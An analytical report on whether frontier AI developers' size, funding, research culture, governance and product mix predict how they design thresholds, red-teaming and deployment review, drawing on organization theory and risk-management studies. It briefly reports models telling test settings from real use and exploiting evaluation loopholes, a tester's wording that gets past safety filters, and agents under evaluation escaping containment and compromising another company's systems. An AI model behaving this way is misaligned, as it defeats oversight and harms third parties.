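# What organizational traits predict how AI developers design their risk processes

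## Risk processes and the traits on which AI developers differ

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds models near the limit of what AI can currently do. About a dozen firms fit that description or come close, most of them American or Chinese. Governments have begun to regulate them, but the companies still write most of the rules for judging whether a model is dangerous, testing it and deciding whether to release it. They publish these rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such a framework (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

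AI developers have little in common beyond the technology they build. Some began as research labs, others as online shops or makers of graphics chips. The question is whether five traits (size, funding, research culture, governance form and product mix) explain how a company designs its risk processes. "Risk process" here means setting thresholds, red-teaming or deployment review.

### One model, three processes

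Suppose a company has nearly finished a model and worries that it could help someone with no training in biology make a weapon. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The company first has to decide on its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It might accept one successful attack per hundred years, or 0.01 a year, that would not have happened without the model. Nobody can test a model for that directly, so the company translates the tolerance into a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards, restriction or a halt. This translation relies on guesses. Suppose 50 people a year would attempt an attack, each with a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model. The threshold then belongs at the level of ability that raises each person's chance by 0.01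 ÷ 50, or one in 5,000.

Few companies quantify risk to this extent. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of seven experts graded nine developers, includes the complaint that frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The institute urged even Anthropic, its top scorer, to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

The next step is red-teaming, in which staff or outsiders deliberately try to make a model cause harm or reveal dangerous abilities. Testers might give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets. Suppose they conclude that the model raises a novice's chance of success to one in 1,000. The expected number of extra attacks is then 50 × (0.001 − 0.00001), or about 0.05 a year, five times the tolerance. The company adds filters that it believes will stop nine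 in ten harmful uses, which would reduce the figure to 0.005. Then an outside tester, given access before release (external pre-deployment testing), finds a way of wording requests that gets past the filters three times in ten. This raises the figure to 0.015, which is again above the tolerance.

Deployment review is the procedure by which a company decides whether to release a model to the public or to its own staff, and under what safeguards. The reviewers can approve the model, send it back for better filters, limit it to selected customers or hold it. If the company's framework contains a pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or release when a model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards, the reviewers must hold such a model until its safeguards improve. Companies have used the intermediate options. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in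 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

A company can document all three processes without connecting them. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and it considered the thresholds effectively non-binding as a result.

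All of this concerns design, meaning who tests, against what threshold, and who decides. How well a process works is a separate matter and much harder to observe. In the example, the novices' trial could miss an ability that a more patient user would draw out, or the reviewers could give in to pressure to launch on time. Bengio and colleagues add a problem specific to AI, which is that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a carefully designed test may still fail to detect a dangerous ability. A trait could easily predict design without predicting performance. For example, a company with a large legal department can write a thorough framework whether or not its engineers follow it.

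### Five traits and how to measure them

Size is harder to measure than it looks, because the usual measures, headcount and revenue, can give very different pictures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by September 30, 2026. Headcount therefore rose less than sixfold in 21 months, while revenue rose fourteenfold in a single year, from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also spent nearly three times as much on computing as on staff, so headcount understates the scale of the operation. If a lab is part of a conglomerate, researchers must also choose between the lab's size and the parent's. The parent's size seems the better guide to how many lawyers and security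 staff the lab can call on, and the lab's size to how many people a decision has to pass through.

Funding covers where the money comes from and what investors and owners can demand. The money may come from venture investors, a rich parent company or public shareholders, and a founder may keep control under any of these. Share of ownership is a poor measure of control by itself because voting power can be almost entirely separate from financial stake, as it is at Anthropic. Financial pressure also matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A company in that position has plenty of money today but strong reasons to keep selling so that it can meet its commitments.

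Research culture is the hardest of the five traits to measure. Two possible measures are the founders' original aims and the share of researchers who work on safety. The founders' original aims stay the same even when the company changes. The share of safety researchers depends on what counts as safety work. For example, a researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also improving the product. Companies seldom publish this share using a common definition, and those that respond to surveys are unlikely to be representative. Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute study returned its survey. xAI did not, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

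Governance form means a company's legal type, owners, board, and any body with formal power over safety decisions. The legal type is a matter of record, but formal powers are harder to determine because a committee that can only advise can have the same name as one that can block a decision.

Product mix is what a company sells and how: consumer apps, access through an interface, cloud services, chips or downloadable models. Downloadable models change the risk process most directly. These are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the imagined company had released its model this way, users could have removed the filters, the risk would have stayed at 0.05 a year, and the company could not have recalled the model after a later review.

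The table compares thirteen developers on these traits as of December 2026. "Very large" means more than 10,000 staff in the whole group, "medium" means several thousand, and "small" means hundreds to the low thousands. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows are based on the filings and agreements discussed below. The other rows are less precise. They record long-standing facts about ownership and business, their size bands are approximate, and details may have changed during 2026. The research-culture column gives only founding purpose because no comparable count of safety researchers exists.

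| Developer | Size | Money and control | Founding purpose | Legal form | Products and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Medium | Public shareholders since November 2026; founders hold 50.1% of general votes | AI safety research | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most of the board | Interface and apps; closed weights |
| OpenAI | Medium | Investors, staff and a nonprofit foundation | Nonprofit AI research | Public benefit corporation under the foundation's control | Consumer app and interface; mostly closed |
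| Google DeepMind | Very large | Rich parent, Alphabet, whose founders hold most votes | Basic AI research | Subsidiary of a public company | Search, apps, cloud; best models closed, smaller ones open |
| Meta | Very large | Advertising profits; founder holds most votes | Social network | Public company | Consumer apps; some open, some closed |
| xAI | Very large | Rich parent, SpaceX, under Elon Musk | General AI research | Part of a public company | Chatbot and social network; some older models open |
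| Microsoft | Very large | Own profits; dispersed shareholders | Software | Public company | Cloud and office software; some small models open |
| Amazon | Very large | Own profits; dispersed shareholders | Online retail | Public company | Cloud; some open, some closed |
| NVIDIA | Very large | Chip profits; dispersed shareholders | Graphics chips | Public company | Chips; open models |
| Cohere | Small | Venture money | Language models for business | Private company | Business software and interface; some open |
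| Mistral | Small | Venture and corporate money | Efficient, open models | Private company | Interface and chatbot; many open |
| Alibaba | Very large | Own profits; public shareholders | Online trade | Public company | Cloud and shopping; many open |
| Z.ai | Small | Venture and state money, then public shareholders | University research | Public company | Interface; mostly open |
| DeepSeek | Small | A hedge fund and its founder | AI research | Private company | Chatbot and interface; open |

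### Who can say no at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Most of the legal forms in the table are ordinary ones in which directors answer to shareholders and executives decide on products. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a more unusual structure on top of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, with trading due to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers got very little say in the company because two single shares hold most of the power, under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October. Neither share carries any right to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust,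 whose trustees have no financial stake and use the share to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company of the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

How much these powers matter depends on the details. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, the votes from their share are divided in the same proportion as the public's, and that the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the holding company. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. The trust had four of its five seats filled in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz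 thinks this looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. He also reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who gets to say no when commercial interests and the mission collide. The trust's main power is to change who sits on the board, which can then change what the executives do, but this is a slow way to stop a release.

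OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. This control depends little on the Foundation's 26% stake. In a campaigner's commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that a special Class N share would keep the Foundation in control of the board even if it sold that stake. (At Anthropic, Class N stock has no votes.) Employees and investors together own about 47%, and investors' returns are no longer capped at 100 times their original stake, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

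OpenAI differs from other developers on safety because of a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Under the memorandum, the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security questions. An ordinary public benefit corporation only has to balance the two. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

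On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, since it covers the release decision itself. Its weakness is that the two boards overlap. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule their own decisions. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026.

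xAI has the plainest arrangement of the three. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed it in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion. Decisions about its models now belong to a company that also launches satellites, and the risk of a bad model is one item among many for SpaceX's board. Google DeepMind's position inside Alphabet is similar in this respect. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body there can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

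### The rules they share

Outside rules require companies to do some things regardless of their traits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from a Washington think tank, finds the same four duties in the three rules that matter most: adopt a safety framework, publish it (with parts removed if necessary), assess each model's risks, and reduce them.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are voluntary, and companies that break them face no penalty. Signatories promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies signed, including all thirteen in the table except Alibaba and DeepSeek. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from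 Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turned much of this into law from January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law names no companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most likely to meet both tests, and all five published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA easily pass the revenue test, so whether the full requirements apply to them depends on whether they have trained a model above the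 computing threshold. Cohere, Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek probably have too little revenue to qualify. SB 53 makes outside audits optional, though developers must disclose whether they used them. According to CSIS, legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois has since made outside audits mandatory.

Companies can use the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, with a lower computing threshold than California's and a wider list of risks that includes large-scale manipulation. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and NVIDIA and the three Chinese developers were not on the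 list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

These rules make it harder to tell which traits explain a developer's risk process. SB 53 applies by revenue, so larger companies will tend to have published frameworks because the law requires them, and a study that found that size predicts having a framework would partly be measuring the law's effect. The rules also specify little about where a threshold should sit, how long testers should have, or who should make the final decision, so the five traits could influence those choices. CSIS interprets how little the Seoul text prescribes as a sign that companies wanted to make such decisions themselves, in keeping with their internal characteristics, products and business models.

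### Why "predict" is a strong word

Even if each of the five traits is reduced to a yes or no, they can combine in 32 ways, so thirteen companies leave most combinations without an example to compare. With thirteen cases, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so modest effects would go undetected. Strong results are also suspect, because a researcher who checks five traits against three processes runs 15 tests. If no trait is related to any process and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" finding is still 54%.

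Adding more companies would not entirely solve this problem, because the traits are correlated. The only two public benefit corporations in the table are also the two companies whose founders talked most about the dangers of advanced AI. If their frameworks turn out stricter, the legal form may be the reason, or the founders may have chosen both the legal form and the strict framework. Among the very large companies, ample funds, public shareholders and older businesses to protect occur together. The thirteen companies also influence one another. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and all of them can read each other's frameworks before writing their own.

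Here, a trait predicts a risk process if knowing the trait improves one's guess about the process and there is some reason to think the trait helped produce it. Prediction in the stronger, strict sense would mean forecasting an unstudied company's thresholds, tests and release procedure from its five traits alone, which no one has done for AI developers.

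## What organization theory predicts

Organization theory studies why firms, agencies and other bodies are structured as they are, and it offers several reasons why a company's traits might affect its risk process. Researchers developed most of its main ideas between the 1960s and the 1990s by studying electronics firms, job agencies, schools, aircraft carriers and a space shuttle. Even if these ideas are right, they might not apply to AI developers' thresholds, red-teaming and deployment review.

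### Size, scope and the pace of change

Contingency theory holds that the best structure for an organization depends on its circumstances, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations. Burns and Stalker reached this view in *The Management of Innovation* (1961) by studying British firms that were trying to move into electronics after the Second World War. They described two extremes. A mechanistic system, which suits stable conditions, splits work into specialized tasks, defines each person's duties precisely and sends decisions up a hierarchy. In an organic system, which suits conditions that keep producing unforeseen problems, people redefine their tasks as they go, and authority goes to whoever knows most about the problem.

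AI changes quickly, so the theory suggests organic risk processes, in which researchers would revise thresholds whenever they learned something, red-teamers would work beside the people training the model, and whoever understood the model best would lead the release decision. But a threshold is useful partly because nobody can renegotiate it in the week of a launch. Burns and Stalker found that firms often use both systems at once, so a lab could run its research organically and its releases mechanistically. However, a theory that allows either form in any company predicts little unless someone specifies in advance which part of the company should take which form.

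Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018), in *Dusty Books?*, think most readers have misunderstood Burns and Stalker. In their view, the book is mainly about how hard firms found it to change and the struggles over power and status that got in the way. If they are right, a lab that moves from research into mass-market products may keep releasing models informally long after that approach has stopped suiting it.

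Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch found in *Organization and Environment* (1967) that departments dealing with different parts of the outside world came to differ in their goals and in how far ahead they planned. The firms that did well in uncertain markets had large differences of this kind but also coordinated their departments well, for example by employing staff to settle disputes between them. At an AI developer, the sales team may plan weeks ahead and the people studying catastrophic misuse years ahead. A company with a chatbot, a cloud business and a coding tool should therefore need a standing review board with members from all of them, while a lab with one product can settle risk questions in a meeting.

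The classic work on size is the sociologist Peter Blau's 1970 theory, based on employment agencies in the United States. It claims that growth divides an organization into more kinds of unit, though at a slowing rate, and that this division enlarges the administrative staff who coordinate the parts. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of units rises with the square root of headcount. Anthropic's growth from about 940 employees to 5,300 would multiply its units by about 2.4, whereas adding the same 4,360 people to a company of 100,000 would increase its units by only about 2%. Size should therefore produce a much clearer difference in structure between Cohere and Anthropic than between Microsoft and Amazon. Later tests on American universities suggest that Blau's theory explains differences between organizations better than changes within one, so a lab's structure may lag behind its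 hiring.

The Aston studies, which a group in Birmingham, England, began in the 1960s, measured how far organizations specialized, standardized and wrote down their work. Larger organizations did more of all three, and those that depended on a parent tended to leave fewer decisions to their own managers. This implies that as AI developers grow, they write down thresholds, hire full-time red-teamers and fix a review procedure. It also implies that developers owned by a conglomerate leave the release decision to their parent, which is Alphabet for Google DeepMind and SpaceX for xAI.

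An organization's size may partly be a proxy for the scope of its task. A 1978 paper, *Size, Technology, Complexity, and Structural Differentiation*, found that task scope mattered more than size for the division of labor, although the evidence supported only a moderate causal link for either. If the same holds for AI developers, product mix should predict specialized review roles better than headcount does.

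### Money and targets

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organizations respond to whoever controls the resources they need. A supplier has more influence if the resource is important, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and there are few alternatives. This theory, called resource dependence, treats influence as separate from votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, but they also sell the company computing power, and given its commitments, Anthropic has to consider what they think.

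Whom a developer depends on should affect what its risk process covers. A developer that sells mostly to banks and hospitals should test for the risks their purchasing departments ask about, such as leaks of private data. One that earns most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions or advertising should test for failures that attract press coverage. Neither has much commercial reason to pay for tests of biological-weapons risk unless a regulator, an investor or its own staff insists.

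Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), considered what happens when a firm has money to spare and when it falls short of its targets. They used the word "slack" for resources beyond what a firm needs to keep going. Slack can pay for work with no immediate return, so a rich parent should mean larger red teams and more patience with a delayed launch. When results fall below target, managers look for a fix, usually one close to hand. In the model, the target itself moves:

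new target = a × old target + b × own result + c × rivals' result, where a + b + c = 1.

Suppose a lab aimed for 100 on some measure of capability and scored 95, while its rivals scored 115. If its next target gives a weight of 0.5 to the old target, 0.2 to its own score and 0.3 to its rivals' score, that target is 50 + 19 + 34.5, or 103.5. The lab's shortfall has grown from 5 to 8.5 even though its model is no worse. If a three-week safety test stands between the lab and its next release, shortening the test is an easy fix. A well-funded lab can still be behind, so funding alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

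### Founding, imitation and paper rules

Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 chapter, reprinted in 2000 as *Social structure and organizations*, examined how the society around an organization affects its internal life. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations* summarizes his argument that new organizations take their form from the conditions of their time and often keep it despite efforts to change it. Stinchcombe suggested that the old form may last because it still works best, because people inside have interests and beliefs tied to it, or because competition is too weak to drive it out.

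Stinchcombe was mostly describing whole types of organization, each marked by the period in which it arose, so OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all founded between 2015 and 2023, should resemble one another and differ from Microsoft, founded in 1975. Applied to individual companies, his argument would predict that labs that began with safety research will keep strict thresholds and pause commitments longer than companies that began by selling software. Weak competition doesn't describe the AI industry well, so persistence there would have to come from the other two causes.

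DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), tried to explain why organizations in the same field become alike, which they called isomorphism. Isomorphism can be coercive, through law or pressure from organizations a firm depends on; mimetic, when firms unsure of what works copy one another; or normative, through shared training and professional standards. AI developers face all three pressures. California and the EU require frameworks. Nobody knows where a threshold should be set, so a developer can easily defend copying a competitor's. Safety staff move between companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, publishes guidance on frameworks.

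In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture looking back at the article, Powell (2023) restated when its theory should hold. If competition selects strongly on performance, organizations in the same niche become alike because the others fail. The article's mechanisms apply where selection is weaker and the field is well structured. Customers select strongly among models on ability and price but hardly at all on the quality of a deployment review, so the theory suits risk processes better than it suits the models themselves. Larsen (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*, found few settled rules and standards around AI and expected such fields to change quickly and provoke dispute. The laws of 2025 and 2026 have added much more structure, so pressure towards similarity should now be stronger. Powell also concedes that coercive isomorphism sounds like resource dependence,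 and a developer that adopts a test because a large customer demands it is evidence for both theories.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how an organization's formal policy can come to differ from its daily work, which they called decoupling. Organizations adopt structures that outsiders consider proper to gain legitimacy and resources, whether or not the structures help the work. If the structures get in the way, staff keep them separate from the work. Goals become vague, the organization counts activity instead of results (hospitals "treat, not cure" patients), and inspections become ceremonial. Decoupling is most likely where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools and research units.

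Anyone can check whether a frontier developer's model writes working code, but it is very hard to check whether its red team has made a catastrophe less likely. The same company could therefore manage its engineering tightly while its safety process is ceremonial, with thresholds too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed them, test reports that list hours of effort, and a review board that has never held back a model. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organizations often act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and they did not consider such ceremony fraudulent.

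### Accidents in careful organizations

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. In these systems, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw (complexity), and one failure triggers the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Perrow doubted that an organization could both let people on the spot improvise, which complexity requires, and maintain the central control that tight coupling requires. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

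Perrow's theory makes product mix the most important trait for AI developers because it affects coupling. A company that serves a model through its own interface can switch it off, which loosens the coupling. An agent that acts on thousands of customers' systems within seconds tightens it, and nobody can recall open weights once they are released. The theory is about accidents, so using it to predict how companies design their risk processes requires assuming that they respond sensibly to the hazard. If they do, companies that release models irreversibly should have the strictest pre-release review.

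Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied organizations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, attributed the record of these high-reliability organizations to treating small failures as warnings, training constantly and letting whoever has the relevant knowledge make decisions. On a carrier deck, a junior sailor can stop a landing. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a red-teamer who can halt a release, and research culture is the trait most likely to give red-teamers that authority. The comparison is limited because carrier crews repeat familiar tasks thousands of times, while a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

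Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how conscientious people get used to danger. Engineers had seen hot gas eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. In January 1986, managers overruled engineers who objected to launching in freezing weather, and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan calls this gradual change of standards the normalization of deviance.

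### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that frontier AI companies are open to the same process. They identify four mechanisms in the accident literature and find each of them at work in AI:

- **Production pressure.** NASA's slipping schedule meant that engineers had to prove a launch unsafe, when previously someone had to prove it safe. Competition between labs puts the same burden on people who want to delay a model.
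- **False assurance from prior success.** Each model that a company releases without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one.
- **Structural secrecy.** Division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, had long handled small anomalies informally and without reporting them.
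- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner for the American regulator. AI companies write, carry out and enforce their own frameworks.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through the procedures. This is plausible and important, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's confident opening implies. They studied three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often the four mechanisms they describe end in failure. Suppose that 90% of organizations heading for disaster have all four mechanisms, and so do 80% of other organizations. Finding the mechanisms at a company would then multiply the estimated odds of disaster by only 0.9 ÷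 0.8, or about 1.1. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the mechanisms in all five industries it covered. If the mechanisms are that common, they are a poor warning sign by themselves.

The absence of disaster is weak evidence of safety, but they also go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat it as evidence at all. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. If every flight carried the same risk, 24 successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 12%, at the usual 95% confidence. The flights were not alike, since no earlier one had launched in such cold, and successive AI models are probably less alike than shuttle flights. The practical advice to demand fresh safety evidence for each new generation of models therefore still holds.

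"Erosion" is an odd word for what has happened to AI oversight, because Barkett and colleagues call AI governance embryonic, and outside oversight has grown since 2025, though from a very low base. Self-certification is a weakness, but AI companies started with it, whereas Boeing's regulator gave up a stronger position. Their most recent example is also weaker evidence than they suggest. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems. This was a serious failure, but it does not show that earlier uneventful releases had led OpenAI to lower its standards.

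The paper proposes a way to tell drift from learning. Revisions to a company's framework should follow new safety information if the company is learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if it is drifting. This is a good idea but hard to carry out. If rivals make 20 important releases a year at random times, there is about an 81% chance that at least one falls within the 30 days before any given revision, so a match in timing means little unless researchers compare it with months without a revision. A rival's release can also be safety information, because it shows what models can now do. And a company may loosen a threshold for a good reason, such as a trial showing that it had overestimated a danger.

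The larger problem is that Barkett and colleagues think all four mechanisms operate at all the frontier labs, and a condition the labs share cannot explain why their frameworks differ. The theory can help explain those differences only if the mechanisms vary with the labs' traits. For example, production pressure might rise with dependence on new revenue, structural secrecy might rise with size, and a board that can halt a release might increase resistance to both.

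### Predictions that evidence could contradict

The table gives predictions for each trait and, in the last row, one for all five. Comparisons should hold legal duties constant where possible.

| Trait | Theory | Predicted design | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Blau; Aston studies | More written rules and specialist reviewers, with the increase slowing as companies grow | Small labs have as many of both |
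| Size | Vaughan's structural secrecy | More steps between testers and deciders | Testers reach deciders as directly at large companies as at small ones |
| Funding | Pfeffer and Salancik | Tests cover what major customers, investors and suppliers want | A change of main funder or customer leaves the tests as they were |
| Funding | Cyert and March | Spare money lengthens testing; falling behind rivals shortens it | Testing time changes with neither |
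| Research culture | Stinchcombe | Labs that began with safety research keep stricter thresholds | They drop strict rules as readily as other companies |
| Research culture | La Porte; Weick | Testers can halt a release | Safety-minded labs give testers no more power than others do |
| Governance form | Barkett and colleagues, extended | Boards with power to halt releases resist commercial pressure | Companies with such boards loosen rules after rivals' releases as often as others |
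| Governance form | Meyer and Rowan | New committees look impressive and change few decisions | Committees regularly delay or alter releases |
| Product mix | Lawrence and Lorsch | Companies with many products have joint review boards | Single-product labs have them just as often |
| Product mix | Perrow, if companies respond to the hazard | Open-weight models get the strictest review before release | They get the same review as closed models, or a lighter one |
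| All five | DiMaggio and Powell | Frameworks grow alike, and traits matter less each year | Gaps between types of company stay the same or widen |

### Large companies have more review and more distance

Blau and the Aston group give reasons to expect better-organized review at large companies, but other work suggests that the reviewers will be told less. An engineer told Burns and Stalker that when designers hand their work over to production, "you get tennis games played with the responsibility for anything that goes wrong". People then see a fault as an annoyance caused by whoever reports it. A product division could easily see a red team's report the same way.

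Low rank makes it harder for people to speak up about safety. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed hierarchy and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the reasons people keep quiet. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had little authority in their team and had to compromise on methods they thought important.

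Larger organizations can review more of their releases but make it harder for findings to reach the decision maker, and these two effects can cancel out. For example, suppose a small lab reviews only 60% of its releases, but a tester's serious finding has a 95% chance of reaching the person who decides. The chance that a release is reviewed and the finding reaches that person is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. A large company reviews every release, but the finding has to pass through five managers, each with a 90% chance of passing it on without weakening it. The chance that it arrives intact is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Researchers comparing the two would find almost no effect of size and might wrongly conclude that size is irrelevant.

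If the large company let testers report straight to the review board, with a 90% chance of being understood, its figure would rise from 59% to 90%. Formal rules can therefore reduce the number of people between the tester and the decision as well as increase it. Barkett and colleagues recommend some rules that would help in this way. Staff would put safety objections in writing, managers would have to answer them in writing, and the objections would also go up through a channel separate from the managers who want to ship. Whether a review exists and how many people stand between the tester and the decision are therefore more useful measures than headcount, which is a rough guide to both.

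### Imitation against founding conditions

If isomorphism is strong, a company's origins should predict its risk process less well each year, whereas if founding conditions persist, origins should predict it about as well as before. Average strictness could rise under either theory, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose that in 2024 the labs that began with safety research score 8 out of 10 for strictness and the others score 4. If both groups score 8 two years later, the gap has closed, as isomorphism predicts. Scores of 9 and 5 would instead mean that both groups had become stricter while the difference from their founding remained.

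Law and shared origins both complicate the comparison. A rule that forces every company up to at least 6 would cut the gap from 4 points to 2 without changing anybody's preferences, and the companies might still differ in everything the rule leaves open. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so similarities between the two companies' early frameworks may be inherited rather than copied. DiMaggio and Powell also did not claim that convergence is the stronger force. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that they only wanted to explain convergence where it occurs, and that their article's influence left a one-sided picture. Powell himself lists practices that never become standard and professions that clash among the things the theory explains poorly.

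Meyer and Rowan offer the most convincing way to reconcile the two theories. They expected organizations in an industry to have similar formal structures but quite different practices. AI developers' frameworks would then have the same headings and risk categories and make similar promises, while each company's founding purpose would still affect how long testers get with a model and whether anyone listens to them. Comparing published documents would therefore make the companies look more alike than they are.

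## Statistical evidence from other hazardous industries

Testing these predictions properly would take many companies and a long record of failures. Suppose a certain kind of board reduces serious accidents by a third. Researchers comparing two equal groups of companies would need to observe about 190 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. AI has about a dozen frontier developers and far fewer than 190 recorded disasters. Banks, airlines, nuclear plants and factories have had enough losses, accidents and injuries for economists to study which organizational traits are associated with them.

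### Who adopts formal risk management

Much of this research concerns enterprise risk management, in which a company manages all its risks together instead of leaving each department to handle its own. Companies disclose little about how they do this, so researchers often treat the appointment of a chief risk officer as a sign that a company has adopted the approach.

Liebenberg and Hoyt (2003), in *The Determinants of Enterprise Risk Management*, paired each of 26 American firms that announced the appointment of a risk officer between 1997 and 2001 with a firm of similar size in the same industry that had not appointed one. Of the traits they tested, only debt clearly distinguished the two groups. Long-term debt averaged 38% of firm value at the firms with a new risk officer and 30% at the others. They estimated that an extra ten percentage points of debt raised the odds of an appointment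 by about 78%. They suggest that lenders fear shareholders will gamble with borrowed money, and that appointing a risk officer reassures the lenders.

This result is fragile. Liebenberg and Hoyt tested six hypotheses, and if none of the six traits mattered, there would still be about an 11% chance that at least one would look as convincing as debt did. Some comparison firms may also have managed risk the same way without using the job title. Because the pairs were of similar size, the study can't show whether size matters.

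Beasley, Clune and Hermanson (2005), in *Enterprise Risk Management*, did include size. They surveyed the heads of internal audit at 123 organizations, who rated their organization's progress with enterprise risk management from 1 to 5. Organizations with more independent directors had made more progress, as had those with a chief risk officer. The evidence on size was weaker. Reimer's *ERM Implementation Synopsis* lists a p-value of 0.01 for board independence but 0.09 for revenue, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

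Only 10.3% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and those with strong programs may have been more likely to respond. A single survey also cannot show whether independent directors pushed for better risk management or whether companies that prefer formal governance chose both independent directors and better risk management. A later study, *On the Determinants of Enterprise Risk Management Implementation*, found that independent directors made a difference only where the chief executive did not also chair the board.

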